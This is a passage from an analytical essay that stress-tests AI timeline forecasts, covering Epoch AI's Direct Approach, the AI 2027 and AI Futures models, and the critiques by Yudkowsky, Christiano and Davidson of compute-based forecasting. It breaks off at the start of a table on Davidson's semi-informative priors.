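| 10^30 | 95% |
| 10^35 | 99.8% |

This cutoff is more gradual than the one in the toy forecast. Non-arrival counts slightly against a requirement of 10^27, even though no run had used even a hundredth of that much compute.

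Epoch AI fixes the exponent at 0.3 and says it only affects the smoothing. That holds for the median requirement, which is only 0.4 OOM lower with an exponent of 1, where the update is almost a clean cut. But the update's rule conflicts with the simulation, in which transformative AI arrives exactly when compute passes the requirement. Under that rule, with compute growing tenfold a year, transformative AI would typically arrive about one OOM before that point.

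### The 5/7 rescaling

Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI makes a second adjustment, multiplying every requirement's distance from 10^25, in OOM, by 5/7. A requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. The fraction is based on a judgement that the bound is probably no more than a few OOM too high, not on any observation.

Applying both steps to the rebuilt bell curve separates the effect of the data from the effect of the judgement.

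| Stage | Median requirement | Share below 10^25 | Share below 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law and polls | 10^35.0 | 11% | 27% |
| After the non-arrival update | 10^36.5 | 0.3% | 14% |
| After the 5/7 rescaling | 10^33.2 | 0.3% | 24% |

Updating on non-arrival raises the median by 1.5 OOM, and the rescaling, which is a judgement, then lowers it by 3.3 OOM. The update nearly halves the probability of a requirement below 10^30, and the rescaling restores most of the lost probability. Reversing the order of the steps gives almost the same median, 10^33.4. With a fraction of one-half, which seems no less reasonable than 5/7, the median would be 10^30.8.

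The information gain from the update is 0.16 bits. Power-scaling also works here because the likelihood is smooth. Doubling the weight of the non-arrivals raises the median requirement by 0.3 OOM, measured before the rescaling. Doubling the strength of the prior lowers it by 1.0 OOM. The forecast is therefore about three times as sensitive to the prior, which comes from the polls and the fitted law, as to the non-arrivals in the record of training runs.

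### Whether "not yet" still holds

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. But Parekh reports October 2026 figures from the *New York Times*, based on Epoch AI estimates, that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, about twice as much as Grok 4. With software improving threefold a year since mid-2023, that is equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^28 FLOP using 2023 algorithms.

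The update can include the newer runs if they did not produce transformative AI, but that has become harder to judge. Epoch AI's definition requires only that a system would transform the world if people deployed it widely, so an economy that still looks normal is weak evidence that the runs did not produce such a system.

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra likely marks the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is the science closest to the Direct Approach's picture of research, because it produces text and needs no laboratory.

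Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's real work, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the top two models on its capabilities index. None met the standard it sets for employees. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, but for literature reviews, writing, coding and similar tasks. This help falls well short of cheap automated research across the sciences. "Not yet" still holds on Epoch AI's definition, though it is more debatable than in 2023.

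Adding one year each at 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP raises the rebuilt median requirement by roughly one OOM, which delays the forecast by about a year at the toy model's growth rate. Leaving out 2026 as too ambiguous to count lowers the median by only 0.3 OOM, so doubt about that year makes little difference to the forecast unless transformative AI is already here.

### Tests of the judge parameters

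Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to stress-test influential compute-based models. Convergence Analysis, an outside group, did this in May 2024. For *Now THIS is forecasting*, it changed the settings of Epoch AI's interactive tool, whose default median was then 2033. In the table, the shift in the requirement follows from the 6.5 OOM rule and the 5/7 rescaling, and the dates are Convergence Analysis's results.

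| Change | Shift in the centre of the requirement | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None (slowdown between 6.6 and 433) | 0 | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100 | up 1.8 OOM | 2039 |
| Text ten times longer | up 4.7 OOM | 2057 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | up 5.7 OOM | 2076 |

These ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Convergence Analysis considered none of the settings wildly implausible, yet changing them moves the median by up to 43 years.

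The tests provide little evidence about the effect of width, because all of them moved the centre. Changing the slowdown range from 6.6–433 to 5–100 narrows it but also cuts the middle value from 53 to 22, and lengthening the text tenfold moves the centre without changing the width. Nobody seems to have published a test that narrows the range around 53. In the rebuilt curve, removing all uncertainty about the slowdown while keeping it at 53 lowers the median compute requirement by about half an order of magnitude. Narrowing alone would therefore make the forecast date slightly earlier, and the whole delay in Convergence Analysis's test came from the lower middle value.

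One OOM also delays the date by much more than the one year in the toy forecast: 3.4 years in the mildest test and 7.5 in the most extreme. Epoch AI's simulation caps spending and algorithmic gains, which slows the growth of compute more the longer the wait. A guess that is wrong by a few OOM therefore causes a larger error in the date in a model with realistic limits than in one with steady growth.

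Changes that moved the forecast earlier had smaller effects. The earliest median that Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, and it explains that the default settings assume 10^25 FLOP was not enough. A forecast made in 2024 can move later by decades but earlier by only a few years. The tool stalled when testers entered values far from the defaults, and its random sampling made results vary between runs, so these dates don't show the full range.

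### A corrected scaling law

The fitted part of the model has changed too. In April 2024, Epoch AI researchers tried to replicate the Chinchilla law. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they read the points off a published graph and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's version of the formula did not fit these points. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. DeepMind also reported a precision that would have required about 600,000 data points, but it probably had around 400.

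Convergence Analysis put both versions into Epoch AI's Python notebook, which uses different judge parameters from the interactive tool.

| Output of the notebook | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Median requirement | 10^36 | 10^34 |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |

The correction brings the date forward by ten years without any change to the polled inputs. This is the clearest case of measurement changing the Direct Approach's requirement. The requirement also depends heavily on the fit. With the median judge parameters from the interactive model, DeepMind's fit gives 10^35, while Epoch AI's fit gives 10^32 if it excludes five of the several hundred reconstructed points as outliers and 10^31 if it includes them.

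The notebook and the interactive tool also give different medians when both use DeepMind's law, 2054 for the notebook and 2033 for the tool. Convergence Analysis suspects that the gap comes from their different judge parameters and the different ways they build the requirement distribution.

Epoch AI's write-up of the interactive model still uses DeepMind's exponents, but with A set to 306, whereas Convergence Analysis lists DeepMind's value as 406. Using one value instead of the other makes a difference of about 0.4 orders of magnitude.

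### Growth inputs and the moving median

Hadshar's team ran the opposite test, keeping Epoch AI's requirement distribution but replacing the growth inputs with forecasts from the XPT tournament. The median year for transformative AI moved from 2036, the default at the time, to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 70% to 38% and 49%, respectively.

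Spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI had assumed that spending on the largest run would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11% and the experts' 6% to 20%. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 250% a year (a factor of 3.5). The 29-year delay therefore came in large part from spending growth rates that later data contradicted, and even Epoch AI's default was far too low.

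Epoch AI's own median has moved as well.

| Default settings as reported by | Median | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | 2036 | 70% | 80% |
| Convergence Analysis | 2033 | not given | 79% |
| Epoch AI's current write-up | 2029 | 85% | 91% |

A dated log lists changes to the model but not the median after each one. On 31 July 2023 Epoch AI replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the measured rate from computer vision, and changed the model to allow for the requirement being an upper bound. In August it fixed a bug that had produced extremely low requirements in a few simulations. On 20 October it raised spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, and raised algorithmic progress slightly. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI must arrive this century.

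The October change is large enough to explain most of the move from 2033 to 2029. If hardware adds about 0.2 OOM a year, the change raised the growth of effective compute from about 0.7 to 1.0 OOM a year. Growth that takes ten years at the old rate would take seven at the new one, which would move 2033 to 2030. The match is only plausible, because Convergence Analysis published its 2033 estimate after the log's last change and did not list the growth settings behind it.

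Even this revision was partly a judgement. Epoch AI switched from extrapolating the spending trend for the largest training runs to the trend for all significant runs because it thought that was sounder. Later spending supports the choice.

The write-up that gives 2029 also gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2025. If arrival by 2025 is ruled out, the chance by 2030 drops from 57% to 52%. The growth settings in the model's technical appendix are unsuitable for rebuilding the model to check these figures, because the appendix still lists the spending growth from before October 2023 and the polled rate of algorithmic progress from before July.

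## Tests on forecasts that extrapolate the length of tasks AI can do

Newer forecasting models estimate the compute requirement from what AI systems can already do, instead of from biology or a scaling law. METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. That length is the system's time horizon. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster extends this trend until it reaches the time horizon that a capable enough system would have. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the effective compute at that point as its compute requirement.

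The required horizon is still a guess. When forecasters began using the method, no AI system could replace a company's programmers, so nobody could measure the horizon of a system that can. Two people who built the first prominent model of this kind gave estimates that differed by a factor of 80. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the requirement at tasks that take a person ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, a much wider range than the gap between their estimates.

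### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with a model that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model, the time horizon version, extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can do. The other, called benchmarks and gaps, estimates when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for the gap between those tasks and real work. Critics mostly tested the time horizon version.

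Each simulation starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. It draws a doubling time (median about 4.5 months, 80% interval 2.5 to 9 months), a required horizon, and the shape of the growth. With Lifland's settings, the doubling time stays constant in 45% of simulations and lengthens over time in 10%. In the other 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. To account for AI speeding up AI research, the model then shortens the time needed to reach the required horizon. Compute has only a minor role, mainly through an expected slowdown in its growth around 2029.

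The 45% of paths with shrinking doublings behave strangely. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

time = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, the total approaches 10T but never exceeds it. If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, regardless of the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

### Changing the starting horizon

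Peter Johnson, a reader who re-ran the published code, tested this by changing the starting horizon. Across the whole model, with starting horizons as low as 15 nanoseconds, the median date ranged from 2027 to 2035, but the most likely year stayed around 2027. When he looked only at the fast-growth paths, varying the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to four hours, a factor of about a million, hardly changed the distribution of dates.

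The table gives the time until a superhuman coder from three starting horizons. It uses the 4.5-month doubling time, Lifland's ten-year requirement and 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research. The last column applies a fix Lifland later proposed.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doublings, as coded | Shrinking doublings, repaired |
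|---|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 12.1 years | 3.6 years | 19.3 years |
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 4 hours | 4.6 years | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |

The millionfold change moves the constant-growth date by more than seven years and the fast-growth date by 11 months. The model also allows for AI speeding up research, which shortens the 11-month shift further. Fast paths make up 45% of simulations, so the median falls just after most of them finish and shares much of their insensitivity to the change.

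The required horizon loses its influence in the same way. Raising it from one month to 1,200 years, the two ends of Lifland's interval, adds more than five years to the wait on the constant-growth paths but only 13 months on the fast paths. A modeller who tested only the width of that interval would therefore find the forecast stable. The stability comes from the 10% shortening, which the original model fixed in every fast simulation. Changing it to 5% lengthens the fast-path wait from 37 months to 51, and changing it to 15% cuts the wait to 28.

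Lifland first replied that medians from 2027 to 2035 were very different results, and that a mode around 2027 made sense if compute growth slowed in about 2029. After seeing the fast paths separately, he agreed that their behaviour was probably wrong. He said he had in effect hard-coded the fast growth to the current horizon, and would have given it a much lower probability if AI systems had started from a horizon of milliseconds.

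He later worked out a remedy. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable starting point should have a longer first doubling. This shifts the whole curve to the right, as in the last column of the table. From 15 milliseconds, the first doubling takes two years instead of 4.5 months, and the forecast responds strongly to the starting horizon. Johnson's test supports the critics on the model as published, where almost half of the simulations barely depended on the one quantity METR had measured. It is evidence against the code more than against fast growth itself. The remedy doesn't change the forecast from the real starting point of 15 minutes, so that date still depends on the choice of curve.

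Johnson also accused the model of counting evidence twice. The time horizons METR measures had grown faster since 2024, and the modellers cited this as support for assuming that each doubling takes less time than the last. But the model separately assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research, which could explain the faster growth without any change in the curve. Lifland answered that the two effects are distinct and both plausible. That is a fair defence of including both, but the same acceleration can't be full evidence for each.

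### The distribution of doubling times

Another objection was that the model's lognormal distribution for doubling times gives too much probability to extremely short doublings. The critic who raised it argued that an inverse Gaussian distribution, which often describes how long a random process takes to reach a threshold, would suit growth better. Lifland compared the two curves at the same mean and variance, for the doubling time of 2.5 to 9 months, and thought they looked almost the same.

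The calculation supports him. The inverse Gaussian puts 10.2% of its probability below 2.5 months, against 10% for the lognormal. The critic then narrowed the complaint to a doubling time that the benchmarks-and-gaps version applies once AI has reached the top score on RE-Bench. Its 80% interval runs from half a month to 18 months. Switching from the lognormal to the inverse Gaussian makes little difference there too, lowering the 10th percentile only from 0.50 months to 0.44.

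The remaining objection is about the width of the doubling-time distribution. From the earlier doubling time to the later one, the mean rises from 5.4 months to 8, while the median falls from 4.7 to 3 and the 10th percentile falls by a factor of five. So the modellers' greater uncertainty produces more very fast forecasts even though the average doubling time is longer. The critic said that an early arrival would be more believable if the fast tail were thinner and the median about the same.

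### The shape of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, deriving the formula above and asking what justified that particular curve, since infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential. The model's write-up had given four reasons.

One argument for acceleration was that AI companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, which counts against acceleration, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another argument was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months since 2019. A switch to a faster constant rate, or a temporary boost, would explain this as well as doubling times that keep shrinking, and Lifland came to agree that it was not strong evidence.

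He relies more on the other two reasons, which are conceptual. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR defines length by how long people take. The horizon can become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute only if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. He also thinks that long tasks draw repeatedly on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than going from one minute to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

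The infinite-horizon argument is sound if such an AI is possible and the definition holds, but it doesn't determine when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition was that it begins somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He once estimated how difficult successive doublings would be without checking what his estimates implied for the model. They implied that the model's curve accelerates too early. He kept the curve because he found no better one that was equally simple.

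titotal also ran the model backwards, to see whether it would reproduce the horizons of older AI systems. The fast-growth curve fitted them badly. The model's multiplier for AI's contribution to research also fell below 1 in the past, as if early AI had slowed researchers down. Lifland traced both problems to a bug. The multiplier was meant to rise from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder, and halfway there the code gave 3.06 where he had intended 1.87. Correcting the bug made the fast curve fit the past much better and the constant curve fit it worse.

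He attributed the good fit mostly to luck, since he hadn't run this check before publishing. The historical data points are also few and come from three different sets of tasks. They can rule out extreme curves, and Lifland rejected one in which each doubling takes 30% less time than the last partly because it fits the past badly. But they are too few to distinguish constant growth from a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. titotal's claim that many curves fit the data is correct, and Lifland accepts it. He still concluded that fast growth deserved a probability above 45%, because of the conceptual arguments.

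Fixing the bug alone delayed the median by nine months. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and Johnson and a few that the modellers found themselves moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%, even though none of the corrections relied on new observations of AI.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one in which compute has a central role. Each simulation follows a leading company's effective compute, which grows as investment increases training compute and research improves software efficiency. The speed of research depends on the computing power available for experiments, coding labour from people and AI, and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The horizon rises with effective compute. In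 most simulations, software accounts for more of the progress than training compute does.

If the next doubling of the horizon takes τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as much as the one before, then a required horizon n doublings away needs

extra compute = τ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Lifland's median for d is 0.92. At that value, the total for any number of doublings stays below 12.5τ, so the modeled horizon still becomes infinite, but at a finite amount of compute instead of at a date. A horizon sixteen doublings away needs 9.2τ, compared with 16τ if doublings don't get easier.

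*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that data support only some of its parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses. The current time horizon and its recent doubling time come from METR. The rate at which AI gains research taste comes from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various measures. The required horizon and the shape of its growth are mostly judgement. Lifland then moves the model's median about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

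Kokotajlo published a small sensitivity analysis of the curve's shape. With his settings, the model predicts an "automated coder" in 2029. This is an AI that could replace all of a company's human coders, a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. With a constant doubling time and everything else fixed, the forecast moves to 2034. If that doubling time is four months, as recent data suggest, the forecast moves back to 2030. So the curve's shape, which he chooses on theoretical grounds, changes the forecast by five years, and his choice of which period of the data to trust changes it by four. Kokotajlo doubts that he should hold the required horizon fixed in this test, because changing the curve also changes what a given horizon means.

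The new model's date for the superhuman coder was three to five years later than the old model's. With median settings, and with each doubling of task length taking less time than the last in both models, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The authors also gave a rough breakdown of the delay.

| Reason for the later date | Delay | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizons grew more slowly than the old settings predicted | 0.6 years | New data |
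| Other parameter changes | 0.4 years | Mostly judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years | Changed assumptions and a bug fix |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Revised projection |
| Software progress also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year | Changed assumption |

About an eighth of the delay came from new measurements of AI. The two-year item comes from two changes to the model. The first adds diminishing returns to software research. The old model had inadvertently left these out, so doubling the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency indefinitely. The second lowers the estimate of how much AI helps researchers while it is still partway to a superhuman coder. About half of that reduction came from fixing the bug that titotal's check had exposed, and the rest came from a more pessimistic assumption.

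The last two items address one of Johnson's objections, that the old model extrapolated its trends without accounting for limits on researchers or on chips for experiments. Adding those limits moved the forecast two years later. The changes made the model more realistic and showed how much an untested part of its structure had contributed to the earlier date.

### Revisions during 2026

The forecasters then moved earlier again. The table shows their median dates for the automated coder, after adjustments for factors outside the model.

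| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a new version of METR's measurements, results for newly released models, and a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

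That reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The faster doubling time has a larger effect, shortening the forecast by 15 months with ten doublings left. Lifland's forecast is a rough control because the update lists no such reduction for him, yet his date still moved by more than a year and a half.

The data had become less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. At four months per doubling, that interval spans more than a year of progress. Cotra, who had since joined METR, explains that the task set includes few very long tasks and that researchers often guessed how long those would take people. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). A forecast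 that depends on horizons of a year or more therefore extrapolates far beyond any task METR has timed.

By August the modellers had stopped relying mainly on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede the critics' main points, that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreements about the curve lead to vastly different predictions. The new model gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and some to AI companies' revenue.

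A simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028.

This forecast depends less on the required uplift than on the current uplift. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift is 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated it, and gives April 2030. The average of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey gives September 2027. Current uplift is a better input than a required horizon because better studies of programmers could narrow its range, while nobody can observe the required horizon in advance. However, the surveys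 may overstate the benefit, and Kokotajlo set his doubling time partly by deferring to colleagues' impressions.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him slightly more confident. He says he chose the settings without calculating the results. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple model's results before choosing his uplift settings. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same people choose the settings for all of them.

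The group also compares events with the dated predictions in *AI 2027*, which nobody can adjust afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At that rate the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison tests the scenario's speed, but getting a date from it also requires assuming that the scenario placed full coding automation at the right point along the path.

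More data may not narrow such a forecast. The AI Futures Project said that another year of results should reduce the uncertainty on average, but that signs of slower progress could increase it by spreading probability over later years, when compute grows more slowly. Lifland's range did narrow from December to August, as his 90th percentile moved from 2085 to 2070 while his 10th percentile stayed at about mid-2027.

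### A surprise in the data

The November revision is the clearest case of evidence overriding the model. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

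They responded by keeping the model and its parameter distributions, and discarding simulations that didn't match the estimate. This works like Bayes' rule with a likelihood of either 0 or 1. Keeping only the simulations with a speed-up of at least 1.7 would provide more than 4.6 bits of information, compared with 0.11 bits from updating Cotra's distribution on non-arrival. The median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" became February 2027. This milestone is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029.

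An update this large is risky because the surviving simulations come from the far tail of the old distribution, where the modellers' guesses had received the least scrutiny. A result to which the model gave such a low probability is also a reason to doubt the model. Adding a requirement for a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 makes the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. Their final forecasts also draw on simple extrapolations of recent progress, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The biggest influence on the final forecasts was METR's estimate, which is partly a judgement. Taking 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale reproduces the 1.7, and the same calculation at the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4.

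The modellers also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress only in AI research. People who expect a long wait usually argue that other fields will hold AI back, for example because data there are slow to collect, and METR's finding fits their view as well as the model's. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration, which would lower the share due to AI. To get from AI research to everything else, the forecast still depends on an assumption that the modellers themselves call very rough.

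## How modellers answer the charge that their forecasts restate their assumptions

Modellers rarely deny that judgement goes into their forecasts. They disagree with their critics about what follows from that.

### The charge

The most sweeping critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who forecast in 1999 that self-improving AI would arrive in 2020. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) calls forecasts like Cotra's a trick that never works. He argues that the arrival date depends on how much compute developers have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. He says forecasters can't derive a date because they can chart only the first of these.

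Yudkowsky compares compute with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems reasonable because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's rounded median was exactly thirty years away, and Yudkowsky suspected that adjustable inputs, such as her halving time for algorithms, had allowed her to arrive at that figure. If careful forecasters would say "thirty years" whether AI were ten or eighty years away, their forecast has a Bayes factor of 1 between those possibilities, and readers should learn nothing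 from it about which is true.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a narrower complaint, that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing. The model gives a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100, but 52% with much smaller hardware gains and 34% with none. The engineer Dan Luu drew the general lesson that anyone who feeds an arbitrary input into a nonsensical model and gets 80% has "basically picked a random number that happens to be 80%".

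### Whether compute is the wrong thing to count

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay rejected his claim. Carl Shulman argued in the comments that compute deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. It has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few, and he reads several studies as showing that hardware accounts for more of the progress than software. This answers the comparison with watts, since adding compute has repeatedly improved AI systems. But it supports only the supply side of the forecast, because even if compute drove all the progress, the amount of compute required would still be unknown.

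Yudkowsky also applied the method to the past. If better algorithms simply halve the compute needed every two or three years, the methods of 2006 should match the AI of 2021 when given about fifty times as much compute. He thinks this is absurd, because deep networks barely worked in 2006.

A chess comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, supports both sides. A program from the 2010s could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more at the 1995 level of play. Software mattered far more at the 2015 level, because old programs can't reach it however much compute they use. A compute requirement stated in terms of 2020 algorithms may therefore mean little if those algorithms could never have done the task.

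Mark Xu, another commenter, offered a partial defence. He thinks each algorithm has a range over which extra compute helps, and that new algorithms extend the range at a fairly predictable rate. Forecasters could then use that trend to convert later compute into 2020 units. He conceded that the original distribution over 2020 units "might go astray", much as a forecast in 1950 watts would.

Karnofsky disputes Platt's law itself in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thinks a trend line fitted to past forecasts would have predicted a date more than thirty years away for Cotra's report. His own median from reading the report was forty years away, and he knew several people whose readings of it gave medians of fifteen years or less. This spread shows that the report doesn't force readers into a thirty-year forecast, but it also means that much of the date comes from the readers.

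In Yudkowsky's own dialogue, his imagined Open Philanthropy gives a better answer to Platt's law, saying that the same method would also have given a date near 2050 if applied in earlier years. A forecaster who always put AI thirty years away would have said 2020 in 1990. But the check relies on later knowledge, which weakens it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power is Yudkowsky's main example, had no reason to allow for enormous training runs, because researchers then could train networks only a few layers deep.

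### Breadth as the finding

Luu misread the rise from 34% to 52% as the effect of a sixfold change in hardware, but the two runs differ by a factor of 864, or almost three orders of magnitude. At that slope, a sixfold change moves the result by about five percentage points instead of eighteen. He corrected his post after a reader pointed this out.

Christiano, who is married to Cotra and disclosed this in his reply, argued that the pattern was unsurprising. The probability rises from 34% to 78% over about seven orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra hardware progress, or about six points per OOM. Cotra's distribution covers about twenty OOM, so each should hold about 5% of the probability. He thought that anyone who takes seriously the whole range of compute, from one brain's lifetime to all of evolution, will get a similar figure, whatever the details of the anchors.

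How much this implies per year depends on growth.

| Growth in effective compute | OOM a year | Probability added each year | Chance within 10 years | Years to cover half of 20 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times a year (rebuilt Cotra model, after spending slows) | 0.23 | 1.2 points | 12% | 43 |
| 2.4 times (the same model until the 2040s) | 0.38 | 1.9 points | 19% | 26 |
| 3.6 times (Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson) | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 28% | 18 |
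| 10.7 times (measured) | 1.03 | 5.1 points | 51% | 10 |

Christiano said the figure was "a couple percent per year", which matches a growth factor of 2.4. He accepts that the requirement is a judgement but denies that its details matter much. On this view, the forecaster starts with broad uncertainty about the requirement and uses the growth rate to turn it into a date. Growth can be measured, so the forecast is more empirical than the critics allow.

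The rule of 5% per OOM works well at today's level of compute. In the rebuilt version of Cotra's distribution, once the requirements that training runs have already passed are removed, the next OOM has a 4.9% chance of bringing transformative AI. The rule fails at higher levels of compute. If compute reached 10^33.5 FLOP in 2020 algorithms without transformative AI, the chance for the next OOM would be 17%, because Cotra's weights are concentrated there. Barnett's narrower curve already gives 9% for the next OOM at today's level. The number of OOM considered plausible is also a choice, and someone who thinks only ten are plausible should double every probability in the table.

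Christiano also argued that the future of Moore's law hardly affects forecasts for the next decade or two. On Cotra's trend, ten years of falling prices add 1.2 OOM, which raises the probability by about six points under Christiano's rule, compared with the 44 points that depend on the trend by 2100. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore much stronger against Cotra's figure for 2100 than against the forecasts for around 2030 that people now debate.

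Christiano found a different criticism most plausible, that perhaps people can look at AI systems and see that they are not far from transformative. He ranked the opposite criticism, that the systems are visibly not close, second. Both would replace a broad distribution with evidence about how near the systems are. The fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived can't provide that evidence on its own.

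### Calling the output a prior

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson accepted in advance the charge that his forecast restates its assumptions by calling his result a prior. He asks what probability of AGI by 2036 someone should give if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had learned each year only how much effort and compute had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defines AGI as programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

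The simplest version treats each year as one attempt with an unknown chance of success. The forecaster picks a first-trial probability, p, for the chance of success in the first year, and lowers the estimate after every failure. At the updating speed Davidson prefers, the formula is

P(AGI within m more years) = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

where n is the number of years that have failed so far. From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failures, and 2036 is 16 years later, so p = 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

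This model is simple enough to test exactly what the data added. The table compares the chance of success in a 16-year period before any failures with the chance after 64 failures. The information gain comes from the same formula as for non-arrival in the toy forecast.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 16 years, before any failures | Chance in 16 years, after 64 failures | Information gain |
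|---|---|---|---|
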